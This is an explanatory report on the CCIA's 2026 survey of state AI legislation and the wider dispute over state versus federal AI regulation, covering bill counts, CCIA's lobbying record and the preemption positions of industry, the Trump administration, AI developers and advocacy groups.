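# The CCIA's 2026 report on state AI regulation: what it says, and the dispute over state AI laws

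## What the CCIA report is and what it says

The 2026 Artificial Intelligence Landscape Report surveys AI bills in US state legislatures. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, released it on 1 December 2026. According to CCIA, nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026 introduced bills to regulate AI, and the interest came from both parties. CCIA places California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states. It also argues that state rules increasingly differ, that the differences burden companies that build or use AI, and that the country needs "a consistent national approach". These findings, and everything below about the 2026 edition, come from CCIA's press release summarising the report (CCIA, 2026).

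The qualification about legislatures that met matters little. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so "nearly every state" means most of about 46. The word "introduced" matters more, because a bill that has only been introduced is at a very early stage in a state legislature.

### How states make AI law

A legislator introduces a state bill by filing it. A committee then may or may not take it up, and many bills go no further. A bill has passed when both chambers approve the same text (Nebraska has only one chamber). It then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto, usually with a supermajority. A bill is "enacted" when it becomes law, though its duties may not begin until a year or more later.

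A count of introduced bills would include both Illinois bills that carried the title Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026, though only one became law. The Illinois General Assembly's status page for the *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), Senate Bill 3312, ends on 22 May, when the Senate sent the bill back to committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the opening formula of the other bill, SB 315, with the new Act. Legislators sent SB 315 to the governor on 26 June, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to another firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duties start a year later.

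Even a bill that passes the legislature may not become law. In 2026 the New York legislature passed A 3411 almost unanimously. The bill would have required AI platforms to warn users that the platforms' answers may be wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November, saying it covered artistic and expressive material and might conflict with free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it.

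CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 per cent (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The headline finding for 2026 is therefore good evidence that legislators everywhere want to do something about AI, but weak evidence of how much law companies now face. Enactments are a better measure of that, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) puts them at more than 100 by 1 July.

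States may legislate on any subject unless the federal Constitution or a valid federal statute prevents them, and Congress has not barred them from regulating AI. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a briefing paper from April, noted that Congress had followed AI closely for several years without enacting a comprehensive framework. The paper attributes this to the range of businesses and consumers that AI affects and how quickly the technology changes. Attempts to restrain state regulation have so far had little effect. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order against such laws in December 2025, but six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described states as increasingly regulating AI despite his warning.

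Congress could still change this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A federal statute can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. It can also set a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, so state rules could still differ. Critics of the present situation call it a patchwork, meaning that state laws on the same subject differ in their definitions, duties or enforcement.

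Some bills contain a private right of action, a provision that lets individuals sue over violations, while others leave enforcement to officials alone. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). CCIA has fought private rights of action in several states, and the term recurs throughout its reports.

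### CCIA and its State Landscape series

CCIA is a non-profit association founded in 1972, with its main office in Washington and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. CCIA says on its website that its members employ more than 1.6 million people and that their research and development spending exceeds $100 billion. As of December 2025, the members included Amazon, Apple, eBay, Intel, Samsung and Uber. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, lists CCIA among its trade associations, and Airbnb joined the European branch in March 2026 (CCIA, 2026). The members therefore include companies that develop AI systems and companies that mainly deploy them, meaning they use them in products or decisions, and state AI laws can impose duties on either group.

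CCIA lobbies, produces economic studies through its research centre, and challenges laws in court through its litigation centre. CCIA and NetChoice, another technology trade group, challenged Florida and Texas laws on social media moderation in cases that reached the Supreme Court, which sent both back to the lower courts in 2024. CCIA also sued Texas over a law requiring app stores to verify users' ages, and a federal judge blocked that law in December 2025.

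The AI report comes from a third unit, the State Policy Center, which publishes a set of State Landscapes every year. The 2026 set also included a report on competition policy, released on 27 October (CCIA, 2026), and one on privacy, released on 13 November (CCIA, 2026). In the introduction to *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025), CCIA explains that legislators often borrow bills from other states, so reviewing one year's bills helps it prepare for the next, and especially for "policies that could threaten innovation and the broader digital economy". The reports are planning documents for a lobbying organisation and its allies, but CCIA also publishes them for a general audience.

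The premise that states borrow from each other's AI laws is sound. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the example of a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, that reproduces the text California adopted for the most advanced AI models. Most of the other bills on that subject had additions of their own, according to the same article. Borrowing can spread a rule that CCIA dislikes, but it can also make state laws more alike, which is somewhat at odds with the complaint about a patchwork.

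### The bills and the warnings

CCIA names four types of bill in its summary of the 2026 report. Safety guardrail bills impose duties on developers of advanced AI models, for example to assess a model's risks and publish what they do about them. Bills on chatbots and children's online safety limit how conversational AI systems may interact with young users. Watermarking bills require AI-made content to carry a signal or attached information that reveals its origin. Digital replica bills protect people against computer-made imitations of their voice or likeness.

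The summary gives few details. CCIA credits California with enacting several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, and Illinois with requiring independent audits of certain large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It names no enacted law in Massachusetts or New York, though it counts both among the leaders in "advancing" guardrails. CCIA's choice of states is similar to that of the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), compiled for its clients, covers only the five states the firm regards as leaders, which are CCIA's four plus Virginia.

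CCIA's warnings come down to four complaints:

- Many bills define their subject so broadly that they catch systems and companies their sponsors did not have in mind.
- Complying with them is too complicated.
- Liability reaches too far, and can make developers and online services answer for what users do or for what an AI system produces.
- Definitions, obligations and enforcement vary between states, which raises costs and leaves companies unsure of the law.

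The first three are objections to particular bills, and a badly drafted federal statute could have the same faults. Only the fourth is an objection to state lawmaking itself. CCIA does not separate the two kinds of objection, and neither does Megan Stokes, its state policy director, when she speaks of "broad and inconsistent state laws". A legislature can fix an overbroad definition by amending it, but fixing inconsistency requires coordination among the states or an act of Congress. In the press release, CCIA does not link any of the four objections to a named bill or estimate the costs.

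### The 2025 edition

The previous year's report, which covers bills up to 30 September 2025, shows how CCIA surveys state legislation. It sorts state measures into six types: safety guardrails, access controls and chatbots, watermarking and provenance, deepfakes, digital replicas, and study groups or task forces. For each type, it gives a short description, a few example bills and a paragraph headed "Impact". Five of the six impact paragraphs contain a criticism or a condition. CCIA says that guardrail bills "could stifle innovation", that watermarks are easy to remove, and that deepfake bills often put liability on companies when they should target the people who misuse the technology. It only praises the sixth type, the task forces, which help legislators understand AI and impose no duties on anyone.

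The key states that year were California, New Hampshire and New York. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed SB 53, on frontier models, and SB 243, on chatbots, and had vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on chatbots and children. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, also on frontier models, and CCIA was asking the governor to veto it. New Hampshire is on the list because CCIA worked with the sponsors of a chatbot bill there, HB 143, to remove a private right of action. In the report's one-page summary, CCIA calls this "a model of constructive engagement" that it plans to repeat elsewhere.

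CCIA also expected California and New York to build on their existing laws in 2026, and thought Connecticut and Florida might introduce new bills on AI and chatbot liability. It predicted resistance to such bills over free speech, lost economic output, jobs and compliance costs. California did enact more chatbot bills, and Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, over CCIA's objections. CCIA did not mention Illinois in its forecast or list it among the key states of 2025, but a year later Illinois had the law on developer audits that CCIA singled out.

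The two press releases make a similar main claim, but CCIA asks for different things in them. In November 2025, CCIA (2025) had already announced that nearly every state had considered AI measures that year. That number could not rise much in 2026, so the breadth of state interest does not by itself support the word "expanding" in the title of the 2026 release. To support it, CCIA would need counts of enacted laws or a comparison of what those laws require. In 2025, Stokes asked that legislation be "precise, risk-based, and workable in practice", which is advice to state legislators, but in 2026 she called a national approach "essential". CCIA already held that position in November 2025, when Wagener published an economic case for preemption, but by 2026 it had made the position part of how it presented the state survey.

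### CCIA's lobbying record

The 2025 edition closes with a table of CCIA's own work on AI bills in twelve states, ranging from one set of written comments in Nevada to entries on eleven dates in California. CCIA records opposition to a bill or to amendments in nine of the states. For the other three, California, Colorado and Maryland, it lists comments or testimony without giving a position. CCIA expresses support only once, for the New Hampshire amendments that removed a private right of action.

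CCIA continued to oppose state AI bills in 2026. In April CCIA (2026) criticised a group of Illinois AI and privacy bills as vague and overly broad. On 22 May CCIA (2026) told an Illinois House committee that it opposed a bill on companion chatbots, systems that can sustain a relationship with a user, unless legislators amended it. Two weeks later CCIA (2026) asked Governor Pritzker to veto SB 315, objecting to its audit requirements. CCIA's December summary describes the same requirements neutrally, as something Illinois "passed". In Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA opposed SB 5 at a hearing in March and requested a veto in May.

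| Bill | What CCIA did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1064, chatbots and children | Joined a letter opposing it, 2025 | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 243, chatbots | Joined a letter opposing it, 2025 | Enacted |
| California SB 53, frontier models | Joined a letter opposing it unless amended, 2025 | Enacted |
| New Hampshire HB 143, chatbots | Opposed the private right of action, 2025 | Legislators removed the provision |
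| New York RAISE Act, frontier models | Requested a veto, 2025 | Enacted |
| New York A 3411, accuracy warnings | Filed comments against it, 2025 | Passed in 2026; governor vetoed it |
| Connecticut SB 5, broad AI law | Requested a veto, 2026 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315, frontier models | Requested a veto, 2026 | Enacted |

CCIA asked three governors to veto the RAISE Act, SB 5 and SB 315, and all three let the bills become law. Those losses are some reason to expect a trade group to turn to Congress, though CCIA does not cite them as a reason.

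The report still has value as evidence, and CCIA deserves some credit for printing its lobbying table where any reader can find it. CCIA is likely to know whether a bill exists and how far it got, since it testifies on these bills month after month, and anyone can check those facts on a legislature's website. Its claims about what a bill would do need more checking. In 2025, while asking for a veto of the RAISE Act, CCIA wrote that the act would make developers "liable for actions outside of their control". Readers should treat such a claim as one side's interpretation until they have looked at the statute. People with no stake in the industry's costs sometimes agree with CCIA, as when Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because of its breadth, which was also CCIA's complaint.

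The choice of subjects also reflects the interests of CCIA's members. Steptoe's tracker has sections on AI in employment and on AI in healthcare and insurance, but neither is among the six types in CCIA's 2025 edition or the four in its 2026 summary. A reader who relied on CCIA alone could conclude that state AI law is mostly about models, chatbots and synthetic media.

CCIA does not speak for every AI company. OpenAI had opposed similar bills before, but it endorsed SB 315, the bill that CCIA wanted Pritzker to veto. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports OpenAI's reasoning that a few large states can set a standard that the rest of the market follows. By that reasoning, a state law could lead to the national consistency that CCIA is asking for.

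## The main views on state AI regulation

The dispute over state AI laws is about which government should regulate AI, how far the rules should go, and who should pay when a system causes harm. Almost nobody in it argues that government should leave AI alone. Some startups and libertarians side with CCIA, and some conservatives as well as Democrats defend state action. The Trump administration wants national policy to override many state rules. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic say they would prefer a federal law but have backed some state laws in the meantime.

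### Narrow duties and one national standard

CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of standing policy positions, contains most of the premises of the industry case. Engine, which speaks for startups, adds the one about small companies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes quickly and has many uses, so detailed rules soon fit badly. Legislators should write flexible rules aimed at particular harms.
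2. Several parties have a hand in an AI system: the developer, the deployer, the user and the supplier of computing power. Liability should fall on whichever of them is best placed to prevent the harm.
3. Developers and deployers should therefore not answer for the harmful acts of users.
4. Companies offer the same product in many states. Where the rules differ, a company has to meet each set, and small companies have the least money to do it.
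5. Only a national rule removes that cost.
6. Therefore, duties should be narrow, liability should follow the power to prevent harm, and one national standard should apply.

The liability principle is known in the economics of law as the "cheapest cost avoider". CCIA applies it in both directions, so a user should not be liable for a flaw that the developer deliberately built in, such as a model that consistently gives biased results.

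But the principle does not always support exempting developers. If someone asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a neighbour, the user is the wrongdoer, and CCIA would have the law pursue the user. Yet the company running the generator may be able to refuse all such requests easily, while the police can only find users one at a time, after the pictures exist. If so, the company is best placed to prevent the harm. CCIA can resist that conclusion only where refusing is difficult or unreliable, which depends on the engineering in each case.

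Engine makes a more practical complaint, that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. It gives the example of AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to keep databases of all the copyrighted material in their training data. Engine told legislators that startups could not do this, technically or financially. It also objects to Oregon's new chatbot law, which it says invites bad-faith claims against small companies by letting individuals sue. But it praises the "regulatory sandboxes" in Texas and Connecticut, which let companies test AI products under relaxed requirements.

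CCIA's and Engine's concerns about company size conflict. CCIA objected to the California and New York bills on frontier models because they single out large developers, even though smaller ones can also build risky models and deployers can modify a model after release. Legislators could meet that objection by extending the duties to smaller companies, but startups like those Engine represents would then have to pay to comply.

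TechNet, another trade group, also wants national standards. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told an Illinois committee in May 2026 that the audits in SB 315 would leave private firms making "highly subjective determinations" about safety without a national standard to apply, CNHI reported. This argument has little to do with cost, and it is stronger than the general complaint about a patchwork of state laws because it would hold even if Illinois were the only state with a law.

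Outside the trade groups, Juan Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law is worth having only if it displaces state law, because otherwise it would just add another set of duties. Londono says the United States has already learned from other digital technologies that a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". In *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, John Dearie makes a similar case on behalf of entrepreneurs and adds that a national framework would increase public confidence in AI. Dearie is president of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, whose corporate advisers include Meta.

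One of CCIA's arguments fits poorly with the demand for a national rule. CCIA warns that a state with overly broad rules puts itself at a competitive disadvantage because other states won't impose the same obstacles. If that is right, the state's mistake harms the state itself, which gives it a reason to correct the mistake. Colorado did so in May 2026, when it replaced its broad 2024 AI Act with a narrower law, though it also faced a federal lawsuit. The case for a national rule is stronger when one state's law changes what companies do everywhere, so that people in other states bear some of the harm.

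### The case for state action

Supporters of state AI laws argue that states should not wait for Congress. People are already complaining of harm from AI, including sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage teenagers to hurt themselves, and automated decisions about jobs and health insurance. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours, but Congress has passed no broader AI law. State laws can protect residents in the meantime and give other legislatures an example to copy or avoid.

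Democratic governors usually make similar arguments. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), Gavin Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, describes California's AI laws as common sense that protects the public while fostering innovation. Republicans who favour regulation tend to talk more about children. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has made AI and children's online safety one of her priorities, and Politico reports that Republican voters worry particularly about how chatbots affect children's mental health.

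The fullest conservative argument comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and children. Jared Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 (12 per cent), from just 12 states, put specific duties on developers or deployers. Many of the others fund research, set up task forces, govern the state's own use of AI or make certain deepfakes a crime.

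Hayden also finds that many states share the same concerns. Thirty-eight states passed laws on deepfakes, 34 on government use or study of AI, and 28 on consumer protection. He concludes that Americans broadly agree on goals including transparency, human control of important decisions, and holding companies accountable for the harm their products cause. Congress could use the state laws as a template.

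The memo's two claims are not equally well supported. Hayden shows fairly convincingly that few state laws imposed requirements on AI companies by the end of 2025, although his sample stops before the 2026 sessions. The 12 per cent figure is low partly because he counted measures such as university grants, which cannot conflict with other laws. A company worried about a patchwork would therefore want to compare the 33 laws with one another.

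The claim about consensus is weaker, because states can share a concern and still write different rules, as Hayden's own examples show. Texas requires age checks on websites with public tools for making sexual material harmful to minors, while the chatbot laws in California and New Hampshire protect minors without requiring companies to verify anyone's age. Hayden concedes that definitions differ and that a new law reflects lobbying as well as what voters want. His memo is a good reply to the claim that the states have nothing in common, but it does not address CCIA's narrower complaint about definitions and enforcement.

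Hayden calls preemption a normal part of American government, but he objects to the broad versions that technology lobbyists have sought, which he thinks would probably have ended state regulation of social media too. He prefers the approach in Blackburn's bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would set national rules but let states give children and consumers stronger protection.

AI safety groups reach a similar position because they fear catastrophes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in an August blueprint for federal law that frontier AI is too consequential for a laissez-faire approach (ARI, 2026). In a companion piece on federal governance, ARI says that states should keep full authority until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong framework. Implementation matters because if a federal statute displaced state law at once but its own rules took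 years to arrive, nobody would be regulating in the meantime. Even once the framework is in place, ARI would let federal law displace state law only where national security is clearly at stake, which it takes to mean cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and explosives, and loss of control over AI systems.

Groups that defend state AI laws often want a federal law too. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan group that lobbies for state and federal safety legislation, wrote in Fortune (2026) that a federal framework would provide clarity that everyone needs.

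The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, bases its argument on product liability. Manufacturers and sellers have long owed their customers a duty of care, a legal obligation to make sure a product is safe for its intended use. The coalition wants legislatures to apply that duty to AI, and points out that most product liability law already comes from the states. On this view, a state law on chatbot harm is an ordinary extension of what states have always done, and preempting it would need a special justification.

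The coalition also uses the industry's point about uncertainty to argue for legislation. When an AI system hurts someone, it is often unclear whether the deployer, the developer or nobody is at fault. A statute can settle that for both companies and families. Child safety gives the argument most of its political force, and Hayden cites lawsuits over the deaths of two teenagers, aged 14 and 16, who had been talking to chatbots.

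Relying on the states leaves out some of the people these groups want to protect. The Fulcrum (2026) notes that a person's legal protection from AI now depends entirely on where they live. A child in a state with no chatbot law gets no help from California's. If the harms are serious and already happening, that is also a reason for a national minimum, which is perhaps why so few defenders of state laws oppose federal legislation.

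### The Trump administration's case

The administration argues that the United States has to stay ahead in AI, that state rules slow US companies down, and that a "minimally burdensome" national policy should replace many of those rules. After his executive order of December 2025, President Trump urged Congress to pass a law that would override state rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The White House published its National Policy Framework on 20 March 2026. It makes recommendations to Congress and creates no binding obligations, as lawyers explained on a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast (2026).

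As White House AI czar, David Sacks publicly called for "One Rulebook for AI" in a December 2025 post, which the Institute for Family Studies (2026) cites in its notes. In March 2026 he complained that fifty states were going in fifty directions and that there were 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures. That figure is for bills introduced. By the count Hayden uses, only 26 of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies.

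The administration also objects to the content of some laws. According to Hayden, it calls certain laws in Democratic states "woke" and cites Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act as examples. Colorado's original law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, and the United States joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought against it, according to the law firm Akerman. Such a law might plausibly influence a model's output about people. Ideology is much harder to see in the RAISE Act, which deals with catastrophic risks and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Colorado has since replaced its original law, which was the administration's best example.

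The administration's argument is stronger without the bill count or the complaint about ideology. A developer usually offers the same model in every state. If California adds a duty, the developer may well meet it nationwide, and people in Ohio then live with a rule that nobody they elected voted for. Americans often accept this for trade within the country, but the national government has a much stronger claim to decide matters of military strength or competition with China. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports some state laws but agrees that states should not end up making national security decisions for the whole country.

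The administration intervenes in frontier AI more than "minimally burdensome" suggests. ARI's August blueprint said the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. ARI is a critic, but Lehane, whose company was in talks with the administration, had also written in July that the government was testing models before it had finished the framework for doing so. Both accounts suggest that the administration accepts some control of powerful models as long as the federal government exercises it. Unwritten federal criteria would give little legal certainty to companies that want it.

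According to Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, members of the newly elected Congress want heavy-handed regulation, but the president prefers a light touch and can veto any bill. Londono sees this as an opening for modest federal rules. The disagreement could equally result in no federal law, in which case the states would continue to regulate AI themselves.

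### Letting a few large states set the rule

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI is pursuing a strategy that Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set the standard for everyone and Congress could then write it into federal law. Lehane told Politico he thought states like California were always going to regulate AI, and the only question was how. OpenAI therefore tried to get those states to adopt the standards it had wanted from Congress.

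In July 2026, after Illinois had joined California and New York, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned states against adding much else, because "policy creep" would bring the patchwork back. He wants federal experts to do the technical testing of the most capable models, but is happy for states to experiment on children's safety, energy, the environment and AI education.

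Lehane modelled the plan on privacy law, where the technology industry obtained nearly identical statutes in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates say those statutes favored the industry, largely because they prevented people from suing. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group, makes a similar charge about the frontier laws. He told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken California's law, and had tried to weaken New York's by pressing Governor Hochul to align it with California's. Gallegos denies that any one interest engineered California's policy.

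If Calvin is right, the laws are alike partly because the same company lobbied for the same text. That would weaken the claim that states arrived at a common answer independently, though it would not make the laws bad. The Illinois bill fits this account less well, because OpenAI endorsed it with audits included. Calvin had expected the company to push for a version without them and was pleasantly surprised.

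OpenAI also supported an Illinois bill that spring, SB 3444, which would have shielded AI companies from liability for some mass-casualty disasters. Caitlin Niedermeyer, a member of its global affairs team, testified for the bill and argued that inconsistent state requirements "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the bill was unlikely to pass and its approach to liability was weak. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. The two companies may agree that states can set standards, but they disagreed about who should be liable when those standards fail to prevent harm.

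They also differ on whether the common standard should become stricter. When it endorsed California's SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also supported the Illinois bill, and CNHI lists it among those whose requests shaped the amendments. But Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state lobbying, told WIRED (2026) that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. Anthropic wants states to go further, while Lehane wants them to keep their rules aligned, and these aims will conflict whenever one state moves first, as Illinois did with audits.

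In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the toughest measures in the framework. Those measures include a risk report every six months, review by an independent evaluator, and some way for government to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Anthropic also says that, even then, federal law should preempt state law only on the specific functions it takes over, and obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

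The demands would apply to Anthropic itself, since they cover developers that use large amounts of computing power and have either over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending. Engine suspects that such rules suit the largest developers, who can afford them. That is a fair reason to examine the companies' motives, but it has little bearing on whether the rules would reduce the risk.

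John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank, defends the state frontier laws and has no AI product to sell. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The reasoning is that nobody yet knows which precautions work best, so rules prescribing specific ones would probably be badly chosen or become outdated. If developers must publish their own precautions and follow them, outsiders can judge those precautions and officials can punish developers who don't comply.

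*Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal law in the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, takes the same view of transparency. Ball thinks there is enough evidence that frontier models could help with cyberattacks and engineered diseases to justify modest action, but that prescriptive rules would cause more problems than they solve. People can therefore support transparency rules while disagreeing about whether states or the federal government should set them. The main weakness of these rules is that developers write the standards they are held to. The Illinois audits do not remove this problem. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, auditors check whether companies have complied "with their own standards", so a company that promised little would pass easily.

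### Where the views overlap and divide

Most parties to the dispute accept some protection for children. The 2025 edition of CCIA's report acknowledged that younger users need more protection online, though CCIA prefers media literacy and tools for parents to legal restrictions. The White House framework also covers children's safety, which annoys Engine because it thinks the subject will complicate an otherwise simpler AI law. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including one on child safety and parental controls, according to Forkast (2026).

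Nearly everyone also says they want a national standard, but they mean different things by it. CCIA and the administration want a rule that replaces state rules. Blackburn wants a minimum that states may exceed, and Anthropic wants a strict regime that Congress must establish before it limits the states' authority. ARI's text on how narrowly to read preemption matches Anthropic's almost word for word, so the two don't count as independent support for the idea.

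There is more agreement on how to divide the work than the argument over preemption suggests. Lehane and ARI would both give Washington the lead on risks to national security and leave states a large role in other areas. The three frontier laws already allow for a federal role. They let developers meet certain state duties by complying with federal standards that are substantially equivalent, as explained in Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Five questions still divide the parties, and facts could settle some of them:

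- **How much have states done, and with whose support?** Sacks points to the bills that legislators introduced and Hayden to the few laws that bind companies. Each count leaves a different impression of how urgent the problem is.
- **Do the laws conflict?** CCIA sees growing fragmentation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, from a firm that tracks legislation, describes the three frontier laws as nearly identical in their definitions and enforcement. Both could be right if states agree about frontier models but not about chatbots.
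- **Who should be liable?** CCIA would generally hold users responsible for their own misuse. The Transparency Coalition would place a duty of care on the companies that make AI, and Anthropic would keep state lawsuits available even after Congress acts.
- **What do the differences cost?** Engine describes the burden on startups without putting a figure on it. The case for replacing state laws is much weaker if the cost is small, or if most of it comes from duties that a federal law would impose anyway.
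- **Who should decide?** The administration and CCIA say Washington. ARI and Anthropic say the states, until Congress passes something strong enough to take their place.

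## How much states enacted in 2026, and how bipartisan it was

CCIA says that state regulation of AI is expanding in 2026 and that interest in it is bipartisan. Legislative records support both claims on some measures but not on others. States introduced more AI bills than in earlier years and covered more subjects, but by 1 July they had enacted slightly fewer AI laws than by the same date in 2025. Republicans and Democrats both wrote AI laws, often on the same subjects, but fewer than a third of the laws had sponsors from both parties.

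### Why the counts differ

Two counts of state AI bills from March 2026 differ by a factor of almost two. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports more than 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., based on the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) bill tracker. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 1,561 bills in 45 states. Engine published a figure of more than 1,500 bills in 45 states as most sessions were ending. That figure is so close to MultiState's March count that Engine probably took it from there, in which case it is neither an independent count nor a total for the session.

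Part of the gap probably comes from what each organisation treats as an AI bill. MultiState includes study committees, budget items for AI education, and bills on autonomous vehicles and facial recognition, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit, uses a much narrower definition. Its survey, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), covers only bills that could affect private companies developing or deploying AI, and leaves out changes to criminal law, election rules and workforce training. For 2025, FPF counted 210 bills in 42 states, while MultiState counted 1,208 in all 50.

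The counts differ much less when the subject is narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) puts the year's chatbot bills at nearly 100, and Engine says close to 100.

Legislative procedure also affects the totals. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce companion bills, one in each chamber, to produce a single law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts both New York companions as bills introduced but counts the resulting law once, which makes the number of bills look larger and the share that became law look smaller.

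Carry-over bills complicate comparisons between years. Most legislatures work in two-year sessions, and 44 states were in the second year of theirs in 2026. Unfinished bills from 2025 carried over in 23 of those states, while sponsors in the other 21 had to file theirs again. A tracker that counts every active bill will count a carried-over bill in both years, and a refiled bill will look new even if its text is old. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) note in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that legislators had filed at least 240 AI bills by 1 February, in addition to many carried over from 2025.

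The cut-off date affects counts of laws more than counts of bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 136 AI laws as of 21 November 2025 and 144 by the end of the year. Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, less than a week too late for a mid-year count.

Counts of state AI laws differ even for 2025, a completed year. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues), which is more than MultiState counted, even though MultiState uses a broad definition. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute put the number at roughly 100 in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*.

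| Count for 2025 | Scope | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, to 21 November | Broad, including related technologies | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState, full year | Broad, including related technologies | 1,208 | 144 |
| Brennen and colleagues | AI laws within a wider survey of technology policy | No total given | 159 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | AI-related bills and laws | More than 1,000 | Roughly 100 |
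| Gluck and colleagues, to October | Bills likely to affect private companies | 210 | 11, with 9 more awaiting a governor's decision |

Of the 144 laws in MultiState's full-year count, 28 put specific duties on private developers or deployers, which is the figure that matters to companies. Another 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 governed only the public sector's use of AI, and 27 imposed no requirements.

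The narrow counts also disagree. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 laws affecting private developers and deployers for 2023, 2024 and 2025 together, one fewer than MultiState found in 2025 alone. MultiState's 2025 list includes a California law on customer service at food delivery apps and a New York law on software that helps landlords coordinate rents, both of which a stricter reader could leave out. Because people can cite a respectable count to argue that states have done either a great deal or very little, comparisons are safest within one organisation's count.

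### More bills, slightly fewer laws

CCIA is right about introductions. By March, MultiState had found AI bills in 45 of the 46 states whose legislatures were due to meet in 2026, and its bill count was already 29 per cent above its total for all of 2025. Bills carried over from 2025 may explain some of the increase. On the other hand, Texas, Montana and Nevada, whose legislatures were not due to meet in 2026, had considered many AI and privacy bills in 2025, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026).

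Babwah Brennen, who directs the NYU centre, counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, so the average per enacting state rose from about 3.1 laws to 3.8.

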